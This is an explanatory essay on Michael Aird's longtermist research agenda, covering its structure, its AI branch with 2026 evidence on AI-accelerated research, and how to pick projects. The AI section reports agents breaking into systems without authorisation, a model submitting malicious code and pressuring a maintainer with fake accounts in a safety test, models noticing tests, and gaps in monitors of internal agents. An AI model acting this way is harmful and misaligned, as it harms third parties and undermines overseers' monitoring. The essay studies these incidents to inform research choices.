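# Michael Aird's "Crucial questions for longtermists" and its use in choosing research

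## What the list is and how it is built

*Crucial questions for longtermists* is a structured list of open questions about how best to improve the long-term future. Michael Aird wrote it for the research group Convergence Analysis and published it on 29 July 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. He meant it to aid thought and communication, and to serve as a kind of research agenda and structured reading list.

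Aird was a teacher and stand-up comedian before he turned to research, according to his biography in Hear This Idea's 2023 podcast episode *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. He worked on longtermist strategy for Convergence, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute, and later on nuclear risk and AI governance at Rethink Priorities. Convergence Analysis later described Convergence in 2020 as a research collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain on strategy for reducing existential risk. Aird based the list partly on their ideas and earlier writings.

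Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists focus on existential risk, the risk of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's people would not count if civilisation recovered fully. A crucial consideration, a term associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is one likely to cause a major shift in which interventions or areas a person favours. Examples include the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. Aird calls a question crucial if its answer *might* be a crucial consideration, so the list can include questions whose answers turn out to change nothing.

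During the 2010s, the money, talent and attention going to these subjects grew substantially, and so did the amount of research. Aird thought the research had become hard to use because it was scattered across articles, blogs, books, podcasts and videos, and because researchers used different terms for similar things and often left unclear how their arguments related to each other. He also doubted whether people could understand and criticise the beliefs behind the various strategies, including their own.

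Aird wanted a list of double cruxes, arranged so that people could see where they disagree. A double crux is a question on which two people disagree and whose answer would change what each of them concludes. For example, one donor might give to AI safety now while another invests the money for use in fifty years. They may share the same values but disagree about whether the present is an unusually influential time. That question is a double crux if each donor would switch strategies after changing their mind about it.

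### Why the list stays at the level of strategy

Aird placed the list within a scheme that Convergence had already published. In *A case for strategy research*, Siebe Rozendal, Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson arrange research in effective altruism along a "research spine" with three levels. Values research, which is roughly ethics, produces a high-level goal. A longtermist's goal might be to minimise existential risk, while someone who gives most weight to the near term and to animals might aim to minimise the suffering of farm animals. Strategy research looks for the best way to reach that goal, for instance by working out how to divide resources between existential risks according to their size and timing. Tactics research works out how to carry out one piece of the resulting plan. If the plan includes easing competition over human-level AI, one tactical question is how to foster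 trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI development.

Each level informs the one below it. Rozendal and colleagues argue that people who skip strategy still act on a model of the world, but an implicit and unexamined one. Their example is the habit of trying to persuade influential people whenever something seems important, which can do harm. They also argue that somebody who learns of an improved method of gene writing needs a strategic picture to see which risks it affects and how to respond.

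The boundary between strategy and tactics is gradual, and each informs the other. In reply to a commenter, Rozendal acknowledged that the spine shows a one-way process for clarity, and that strategy needs a lot of feedback from the levels below it.

The case for working on strategy rests on a model of how a field matures. Progress is slow at first because the problems are messy and entangled, and the field needs "disentanglement", which means structuring it, identifying its central questions and clarifying its concepts. Then results start to suggest new questions, and value accumulates quickly. Later, the big questions have been answered or proved intractable, and effort should shift towards tactics. Rozendal and colleagues placed existential risk research near the start of this process. Aird's list is a clear example of disentanglement. It is also close to what Aird and three colleagues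 call mapping the space in Convergence Analysis' *Four components of strategy research*, although it maps questions rather than interventions and their consequences. In their account, mapping comes before constructing strategies, modelling their effects and choosing between them.

A commenter on the strategy post doubted that the field was so young, suspecting that this type of desk research had found almost all the crucial considerations it reliably could, though many more might exist. Kristoffersson was more hopeful. The objection weakens the case for Convergence's wider programme more than the case for the list, since Aird was mostly gathering questions that people had already raised. It also affects how much anyone can expect from trying to answer those questions.

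Aird took longtermism as a starting assumption and mostly set moral questions aside, rather than covering higher-level topics such as population ethics, the moral status of animals, or the choice between longtermist causes and global health. He valued detailed work on single topics, such as the post *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, but he linked to it rather than including that level of detail, because he wanted the list to be a manageable size and readers to keep sight of the overall picture.

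The list is written for longtermists, but Aird notes that most of its questions also matter to people who want to reduce existential risk for other reasons, such as the harm a catastrophe would do to people alive today or the belief that technology may soon transform the world.

### Which questions qualify

Aird mostly kept to questions of three kinds:

- Longtermists hold different beliefs about the question, and those beliefs play an explicit part in the strategies they choose.
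- Some longtermists think that learning more about the question, or changing their minds on it, would change their strategy.
- Some longtermists seem not to have noticed the question, and noticing it might affect what they do.

Aird left out questions on which nearly all longtermists agree, including those on which they agree by definition. Such questions cannot explain why one longtermist works on pandemics and another on AI, though they may matter a great deal in an argument with someone who isn't a longtermist.

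Aird says that all the questions he selected can be seen as revealing a double crux. That description fits open disagreements well and the other two kinds of question more loosely. If a single researcher is unsure about the odds of recovery from a collapse, the question could change a decision without involving any disagreement. Someone who has never thought about the question holds no belief to disagree with. In all three kinds, answering the question, or just asking it, could change someone's choice.

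All three are also claims about what longtermists believe, and Aird had no systematic data on that. He listed collecting such data as a possible next step for others. In the meantime, he based the selection on his own reading of the field and on comments from colleagues.

The total risk from natural causes was a hard question to sort. The usual argument is that humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so the chance that one of them destroys it in the next century must be fairly low. In his working notes, Aird calls this definitely important to many longtermists' views, but wonders whether any of them dispute it. If none do, the question should be dropped. But some longtermists may not have heard the argument, and so may spend their careers on supervolcanoes, which is a reason to keep it. He did not settle this in the notes.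 In the published post, he kept natural pandemics in the main list, including the question of how far the survival argument applies to them, and moved the other natural risks to a side document.

The list also includes some moral questions, because Aird accepts that even convinced longtermists can differ on how much reducing suffering matters compared with increasing happiness, and on which beings have moral status. Two examples are whether the experiences of sentient digital beings would matter morally, and how hard it is to create pleasure compared with pain.

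### Eighteen topics and their branches

The list has four groups, which between them hold 18 topics.

| Group | Topics |
|---|---|
| "Big picture" questions (7) | Reducing existential risk; improving the future in other ways; unnoticed or unforeseen risks and causes; timing of work and donations; forecasting and investigating future developments; communication and movement-building; comparative advantage of longtermists |
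| Emerging technologies (4) | AI; biorisk and biotechnology; nanotechnology; interactions between technologies |
| Specific existential risks (3) | Nuclear weapons; climate change; totalitarianism and dystopias |
| Non-specific risks, risk factors and security factors (4) | Global catastrophes and collapse; war; institutions and decision-making; existential security and the Long Reflection |

A risk factor is something that raises existential risk without itself being an existential catastrophe. A war between great powers might be one. Existential security is a condition in which humanity has reduced existential risk and can keep it low. The Long Reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once it has reached existential security, would work out what it values before taking irreversible steps.

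Most topic titles begin with "Value of, and best approaches to", so each of these topics covers both whether a kind of work is worth doing and how to do it. Aird lists broad questions under each title, and under those the narrower questions that help answer them. Under timing, for example, he asks how people's leverage over the future will change, and under that, how the neglectedness of longtermist causes will change. He later wrote a separate post on timing.

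The branches differ greatly in length. The one on AI has more than two dozen questions, while those on interactions between technologies and on improving institutions have only a title. Some of the grouping is for convenience. For example, Aird put natural pandemics under emerging technologies because his main concern in that topic was engineered pandemics.

The nuclear branch is short enough to follow to the end. It has one broad question, how high the existential risk from nuclear weapons is, and Convergence Analysis divides it into three: how likely various types of nuclear war are, how likely various severities of nuclear winter are given a certain war, and what each severity of winter would do. Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning targets blocked sunlight. Aird gives no formula, but the three parts fit together as one:

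*Risk = the sum, over every type of war and every severity of winter, of P(war) × P(winter, given that war) × P(existential catastrophe, given that winter).*

The most detailed questions fall under the types of war. They cover which countries would fight, how many weapons they would use, how likely accidental launches are, how likely one is to escalate into war, and whether the attackers would choose counterforce or countervalue targeting. Luisa Rodriguez's *How many people would be killed as a direct result of a US-Russia nuclear exchange?* explains that countervalue targeting aims at an enemy's biggest cities and industries, while counterforce targeting aims at its nuclear forces, such as weapons stores and bomber bases, to prevent retaliation. Counterforce targeting takes a huge and technologically sophisticated arsenal, so the answer to the targeting question depends partly on which countries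 fight.

Targeting also affects the second term of the formula. In a 2019 talk, *The likelihood and severity of a US-Russia nuclear exchange*, Rodriguez argued that burning cities give off a lot of sooty smoke, while strikes on remote missile silos give off little. One intervention is therefore to persuade nuclear-armed governments to rely less on targeting cities (countervalue targeting). A donor who thinks these governments would target silos anyway has much less reason to fund that work than one who expects them to target cities.

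The intervention is Rodriguez's, however. Aird includes a question about the best approaches to reducing the risk for AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, but not for nuclear weapons, despite that topic's title. The branch also covers the effects of nuclear war only through nuclear winter. The collapse of trade and government after a war falls under the topic of global catastrophes and collapse.

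Aird uses this branch to illustrate how far he breaks questions down. He includes the choice between counterforce and countervalue targeting but leaves out which cities an attacker would hit, and he admits to "some arbitrariness" in the level of detail. Stopping there is sensible enough, since few people would change their strategy if they knew which cities would be hit. It is harder to see a rule elsewhere in the list, which gives the minimum human population for genetic diversity its own entry but covers the whole subject of better institutions in a single line.

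### The notes behind the list

The post is nearly all questions. Aird linked each of the four groups of questions to a Google document of notes and sources. He invited readers to comment and said he would keep adding links for the foreseeable future. A fifth document holds questions that seemed less important to him, or on which he could not tell whether longtermists disagreed.

Aird warns at the top of that fifth document that it is unpolished, and explains that an asterisk marks a work he had not properly read. The asterisks are useful because they separate the works he could vouch for from those that only looked relevant. The entries range from a bare heading to several long quotations. The entry on whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software, lists questions suggested by Denis Drescher, including whether emulations will arrive before artificial general intelligence.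 In several other entries, Aird questions in a note to himself whether the topic affects anyone's decisions.

Aird asks that about the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation, and quotes an exchange that bears on it. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that the case for reducing existential risk is much weaker if we are simulated, partly because the future is then more likely to be short. Carl Shulman replies with an invented example in which people at a pivotal moment in history influence 10^60 future lives and have their own lives simulated 10^50 times, with copies that can't affect anything beyond themselves. The copies then account for a tiny share of the total influence, so the value of a strategy still depends almost entirely on the people who are not simulated. If Shulman is right, a longtermist can believe in the simulations and act as before, and the question is not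 crucial in Aird's sense. Aird left it in the side document with both views.

Aird had a different reason for leaving out questions about the likelihood and danger of races to develop AI. He thought these topics were definitely important but worried that drawing attention to them could be hazardous, so he kept the questions in the side document too. Anyone with the link could read that document.

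## The AI questions and where they stand

The AI branch has six main questions, from whether advanced AI is possible to what to do about it. By December 2026, the evidence had largely settled whether such AI is possible and had narrowed the disputes over its form and timing. People still disagree widely about the size of the risk and the best response.

### Whether AGI or transformative AI is possible

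Aird asks whether humanity can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI (TAI), and whether it is likely to. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and TAI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A longtermist who answered no would have little reason to work on AI instead of pandemics or nuclear weapons.

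*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a debate a decade ago over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come within 20 years. Today even people who are relatively sceptical of existential risk often expect AGI within five or ten years.

TAI is harder to settle because it is defined by its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that they still call "normal". Someone can accept that comparison and expect the transformation to take decades, so the current dispute is about speed.

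### What form it will take

Aird contrasts AGI agents with comprehensive AI services. An AGI agent is a single general system that pursues goals across many kinds of task. Aird links the latter to *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler describes many systems that each do a bounded task and together reach superhuman ability, though none has long-term goals. Developing new AI systems is one of the services.

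A researcher who expects advanced AI to take the form of agents should study what goals a system acquires and whether it would resist correction, while one who expects services has more reason to study how the systems combine and who gets to use them.

The agents of 2026 have features of both. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. That division of labour looks like services, since each agent is assigned a limited job. But the agents are general models that choose their own steps, including some that nobody wanted. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, links to an OpenAI report on a breach of the company's own research infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during evaluations called ExploitGym. OpenAI lists the breach among its misalignment reports. The evaluator METR has also investigated how agents reasoned and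 collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

The question is narrower because general agents exist and work in groups. A researcher who studies only lone agents or only bounded tools will therefore miss part of the problem.

### When it will come

Under timelines, Aird asks how hard various AI developments are, how much effort will go into them, whether progress will be discontinuous, how much individual insights matter, whether past trends will continue, and whether anyone will know in advance that transformative AI is close. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research by 2028 should choose work that produces results within a year or two, such as testing the systems that monitor agents inside companies. If they instead expect it around 2040, they have time to train researchers and reform institutions.

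The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

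METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a far larger speed-up for the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth:

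*Required speed-up in algorithmic progress = 2 + (growth rate of compute ÷ old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)*

If algorithms used to improve as fast as compute grew, algorithmic progress must triple. If they used to improve twice as fast, it must rise 2.5 times. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if that matters as much as labour, labour must speed up by the square of this figure, or 4 to 9 times. Since new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra puts the labour speed-up needed now at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

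All of this assumes that AI caused the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still active in late 2026, offers another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) later than OpenAI did. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this explanation. The reasons for crediting AI are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is better.

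The second body of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it goes through reinforcement learning. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, tested on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

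gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary causes explain most of the bend. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once.

#### Jumps, overhangs and advance warning

gw's explanation relies on a "compute overhang", a small version of something Aird asks about. A hardware overhang exists when the world has much more computing power than its AI programs can use well. Someone who then finds a better program can run it at once on all that hardware, and capability jumps. Without an overhang, progress has to wait for new chips. The "software-only singularity" relies on a similar idea: AI systems keep finding ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months.

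The data do not yet show whether AI progress is jumping or just getting faster. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that it fits fairly well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no external tools.

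People who extrapolated from past trends have recently guessed too low. METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months, but doubles about every three and a half for recent models. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, METR's estimate for one new model was already about 12 hours. The uncertainty was huge (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

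People inside AI companies may be able to tell that TAI is close well before anyone else can. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure than two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

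#### Fast capability and slow effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They want research on how to shorten such delays safely.

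METR's figures don't contradict this, because METR measured models, not their effects on society. The conflict is over AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If the most important parts of AI research are open-ended, acceleration could stall there. It could also continue for some time with people directing the work, which METR found they still do.

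In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed in November how far this could go. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, gave a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. Serious views on timelines vary less than they did when people argued about centuries, but the best choice of career still depends on which of these two views is right. Researchers also still disagree about whether AI progress will be discontinuous.

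### How much longtermists should prioritise AI

The answer to this question determines whether a person or donor should choose AI over another cause, and affects which AI problems are worth choosing. Aird breaks the question down into how high the existential risk from AI is, how hard safety is, whether others will handle it without longtermists' help, whether AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, and whether it could change the long-term future in ways short of catastrophe.

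Estimates of the risk still differ widely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Measurements of research speed do little to resolve this disagreement and provide almost no information about suffering risks. The evidence from 2026 is more directly relevant to whether other people will deal with the problem.

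#### Will companies solve safety because they need to?

Aird asks how far developers will solve safety problems just to make AI more capable or useful. There is a good argument that they will, because customers don't want agents that ignore instructions, and a company can't hand its research to agents that fake results. Patel's guests also discussed whether misalignment would slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor. If developers will solve such problems anyway, a safety researcher should leave ordinary reliability to them and look for failures that don't hurt sales.

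Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that a model can recognise that an attack would be harmful and still carry it out. In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off, and the institute found no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

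Newer Claude models attacked less often, as one would expect from the commercial argument. But they also remarked more often that they were being tested. If they behave well because they notice the test, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

Companies also need safeguards that customers never see. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

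In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, still writes of "our uncertainties about alignment." The evidence so far supports a narrower version of the commercial argument, that companies have strong reasons to fix the failures users notice. People still disagree about whether that will be enough for systems that do most of their work unobserved.

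#### Does clearer evidence appear, and does it help?

Aird also asks whether clearer evidence of AI risk would appear if AI is risky, and whether people would then behave better. If the answer to both is yes, it makes sense to prepare laws and safety standards that governments can adopt after a serious incident. If evidence won't change behaviour, there is less reason to do that and more reason to do technical work that doesn't depend on political will.

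The OpenAI breach and the UK test have provided evidence from real systems rather than thought experiments, but neither shows how likely a catastrophe is. How much they should change anyone's view also depends on how likely such incidents would be if AI were fairly safe.

The companies have responded mostly with statements and data. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as a step towards shared safety measures. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own figures and a list of drawbacks.

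Anthropic also voluntarily gave METR access, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

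No frontier-AI bill had passed the US Congress by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer. Three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill immediately, those measures would start in mid-2028, by which time Kokotajlo expects companies to have automated AI research.

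It is fairly clear that warning evidence can appear before a catastrophe, which answers the first half of Aird's question. Such evidence has led to more openness and more draft laws, but not yet to a binding federal limit, and people still disagree about whether it will lead to one in time.

### What forms a catastrophe might take

Aird asks what forms an AI catastrophe might take and how likely each one is, and lists no sub-questions. The answers affect the choice between making AI systems trustworthy and making society harder to damage.

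Kokotajlo thinks misaligned AIs will probably be "running the show" within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, so he puts alignment and slowing down first. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that alignment or keeping models out of the wrong hands can be enough. They call for a broad set of defences and consider society's resilience the most neglected of these.

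Both sides can cite the incidents of 2026, in which agents broke into computer systems without authorisation. Such break-ins could be part of a takeover, but they are also the sort of attack that better security can stop. Another crux between Patel's guests, as he describes it, is how AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink humans would treat them, and how much it matters that today's models mostly seem nice. This remains disputed because no current test settles it.

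### Which approaches are best

Aird's last main question covers how valuable it is to work on near-term or less extreme problems, how much governance matters and which types matter most, and how safety work might do harm.

The distinction between near-term and extreme problems has become less useful for choosing work. Better monitoring of agents would help with both the break-ins of 2026 and a later loss of control. Governance work has also become more concrete because there are now specific bills and proposed limits to assess. But people still disagree about whether to put more effort into pausing development, setting limits on models or building resilience.

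Aird also asks whether safety work might speed up AI development, and whether that would increase existential risk overall. One argument that it speeds up development follows from the commercial case for safety. If companies hesitate to give research to agents they can't trust, misalignment slows development, and a researcher who makes agents trustworthy speeds it up. Evaluating the risks can also speed up development by spreading knowledge. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

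*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's worries that a cap on pretraining might lead companies to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own alignment problems, and to use the delay to find better training methods. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which a cap on pretraining loss alone would not have covered.

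Pachocki argues for publishing OpenAI's figures. He accepts that this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that. METR's experience offers some support, because it was able to publish its main conclusions about risk without the most sensitive details. However, readers then have to take much of the assessment on trust.

None of these arguments includes an estimate of how much safety work speeds up development, so the question is still disputed. The answer matters for someone choosing between making agents more reliable and testing whether companies can catch unreliable ones. One reason to prefer the testing is that companies will pay for reliability work anyway, and that work probably does more to speed up research.

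### What the 2020 branch lacks

The branch has no explicit question about AI automating AI research, now the main issue in arguments about timelines. The closest questions are how much effort will go into AI developments and whether progress beyond human-level AI will be discontinuous. A reader in 2020 could easily have taken "effort" to mean money and human researchers. A current version would need to include how much AI speeds up AI research and whether each gain makes the next one come faster. Kapoor and colleagues put a related question first in their research agenda, how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement.

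The branch also lacks a question about what outsiders can know. Aird asks whether "we" will know when TAI is coming, but companies now have unreleased models and data that most researchers never see. The branch has no direct question about whether to slow AI down either, although the "big picture" group includes one about how speeding up development in general would affect existential risk.

Convergence Analysis placed digital sentience in the "big picture" group rather than the AI branch, under how good the future might be if no existential catastrophe occurs. The questions include whether people can and will create sentient digital beings, and whether they might create some by accident. Someone looking for research topics on the welfare of AI systems has to start with this group.

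## Getting from the list to a research project

At the end of the post, Convergence Analysis describes the further work it would like to see. Readers could discuss one topic in more depth, try to answer a question, or add questions and references to the list. They could study how beliefs about the questions relate to each other and to people's choices, perhaps by drawing a map or running a survey. They could also build formal models that let people enter their own beliefs and see what those beliefs imply.

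None of this tells a reader which question to take. Aird did not rank the questions, and he gave no method for selecting one.

Other lists have had the same trouble. In April 2020, *A central directory for open research questions* (Aird, 2020) gathered dozens of collections of research questions. When Aird reviewed the directory in December 2021, he knew of nobody who had definitely used it to pick a project and then finished that project. A commenter, EdoArad, said no one had contacted him about taking anything from his own list. He thought that even a small contribution takes a lot of time, and that people find it hard to work alone on someone else's problem when they have their own view of what matters. Users don't always report back, so the directory may have helped more people than Aird knew. One reader said he returned to it from time to time when deciding what to research next.

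EdoArad's explanation suggests starting from a decision that somebody already faces and using the list to find out what it depends on. The procedure below is a reconstruction along those lines, which neither Aird nor Convergence proposed:

1. Write down the choice you face.
2. Find the questions on which it turns.
3. Check whether they are still open.
4. Narrow one of them to something you can finish.
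5. Name who would act on the answer.
6. Compare the project with other uses of your time.

Lena, an invented researcher, is the example throughout. She has funding for a year and is considering two projects. In project A, she would draft laws and safety standards for governments to adopt after a serious AI incident. In project B, she would improve the tools that AI companies use to monitor their own agents, which would be useful whatever governments do.

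### Finding the questions on which a choice turns

The choice might be between causes, between projects within a cause, or between working now and building skills for later. The choice needs to be specific, because the answer to "how can I help with AI?" depends on nearly every question in the AI branch, while Lena's choice depends on only a few.

A simple test is to write next to each question why you want to know the answer and what you would do differently under each possible answer. A question passes if the answer would change what you do. Suppose someone who lobbies the US government wants to know when AI will automate AI research. If it happens before 2029, they should brief the officials now in power. If it happens during the next presidential term, they have time to build relationships and prepare plans for the next administration. If it happens later still, they could try to get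 more capable people into government.

Lena's choice depends mainly on whether clearer evidence of AI risk would appear and lead to better behaviour, which is one of Aird's questions. How high AI risk is overall may be among the most important questions on the list, but it matters much less to her choice because a higher risk makes both projects more valuable.

The same question can also matter to one person and not another. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that research on timelines was worth his time. He thought that even if he persuaded everyone to move their median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2032, people might still choose their work mostly by tractability, neglectedness and personal fit. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session, Cotra (2021) agreed that such a shift might have a surprisingly small effect on many individual careers. But she thought that many other people,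 especially those early in their careers, should change their plans substantially in response, and that the shift would also affect the priorities of her employer at the time, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

This test is needed because the list is not a ranking, and having its own entry doesn't show that a question is important. One example is the entry on the minimum human population for genetic diversity. A commenter with a background in population biology imagined a catastrophe that left 10,000 people in about a hundred scattered groups, and argued that bad environmental conditions, chance fluctuations in numbers, or the loss of knowledge and technology would be more likely to wipe them out than inbreeding. Aird replied that he had already suspected this. He had included genetic diversity mainly because he had seen it in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and had left out some of the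 other factors because he hadn't thought of them.

### Checking whether the question is still open

Someone may have answered all or part of the question since 2020. Aird warns in his directory, which he last updated in December 2022, that some of its questions may no longer be open. The readings in his notes are useful for the history of an argument, but a researcher who starts with them may spend months on an outdated version of the dispute. Starting with the newest work and reading backwards is safer.

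*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) shows how this can happen, with a diagram that links disputed hypotheses to the research approaches they support. One hypothesis is that the machine learning methods of the time would scale up to human-level AI. People who accept it have reason to work on the safety of current systems. The diagram's notes give two reasons to choose foundational research instead, meaning work on basic concepts such as agency. A researcher might doubt that machine learning will scale, or might think that alignment needs a deeper understanding of intelligence even if machine learning does scale.

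The first reason is much weaker in 2026, because general machine learning models can now do hours of research work unaided, but the second still holds. A researcher can therefore keep using this part of the map but has to update the evidence. In October 2021, a reader who was turning the diagram into a numerical model asked whether it was still relevant to anyone's plans.

Half of Lena's question is settled, since warning evidence has already appeared. Whether governments will act on it is still open.

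#### Questions that can wait

Some questions are open but not worth answering yet, because AI may soon do this kind of research itself. If AI multiplies the world's capacity for strategy research a hundredfold before anyone needs the answer, a year of human work now will add very little. That is a good reason to postpone work on how humanity should divide up distant galaxies, but not on how to keep early AI systems from misleading the people who rely on them for research.

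The discount for waiting is easy to estimate roughly:

*Value of working on it now ≈ value if no AI help comes × (1 − chance that AI help comes in time)*

A 50% chance halves the value of the work, and a 90% chance cuts it by nine tenths. One project is often more than twice as valuable as another, so a 50% chance alone is no reason to drop a question. People disagree about how often anyone can be 90% sure. AI might improve at engineering well before it improves at conceptual work, and outsiders might not get access to the best systems. People may also need an answer early, so that the idea has time to spread.

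The formula also does not show that a researcher should design the project for the case where the help does not come, because research done now matters mostly in that case. The researcher should ask how much anyone could achieve without the help.

Questions about decisions that will be hard to reverse should not wait, and neither should work that takes a long time to complete, such as building defences against engineered pandemics. In *What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, an essay prompted partly by a retreat session on which questions need answers soon, the author worries both about leaving too much to AI and about leaving too little. Lena's question cannot wait, because a draft law is most useful if it exists before the incident.

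### Narrowing it to something you can finish

Most entries on the list are far too big for one project. Two weeks after publishing it, Aird expanded a single topic in *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations* (MichaelA, 2020), which covers whether to spend money and effort now or save them for later. He broke the topic into 15 questions and explained what each answer would favour. He thought each question still deserved at least its own post, and that some could occupy a whole research community.

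One line of questions in the post, about how well it works for a donor to invest now and give later, leads to a manageable project. The plan fails if a government or someone else seizes the fund, so Aird asks how often that happens over the long run. The economist Phil Trammell argues that the average rate doesn't matter, because investors generally earn higher interest to compensate for the risk. But it does matter whether the rate rises as a fund grows, since a huge fund may be a more tempting target or may be better defended. A researcher could study that in a few months by tracing what happened to a sample of very large endowments.

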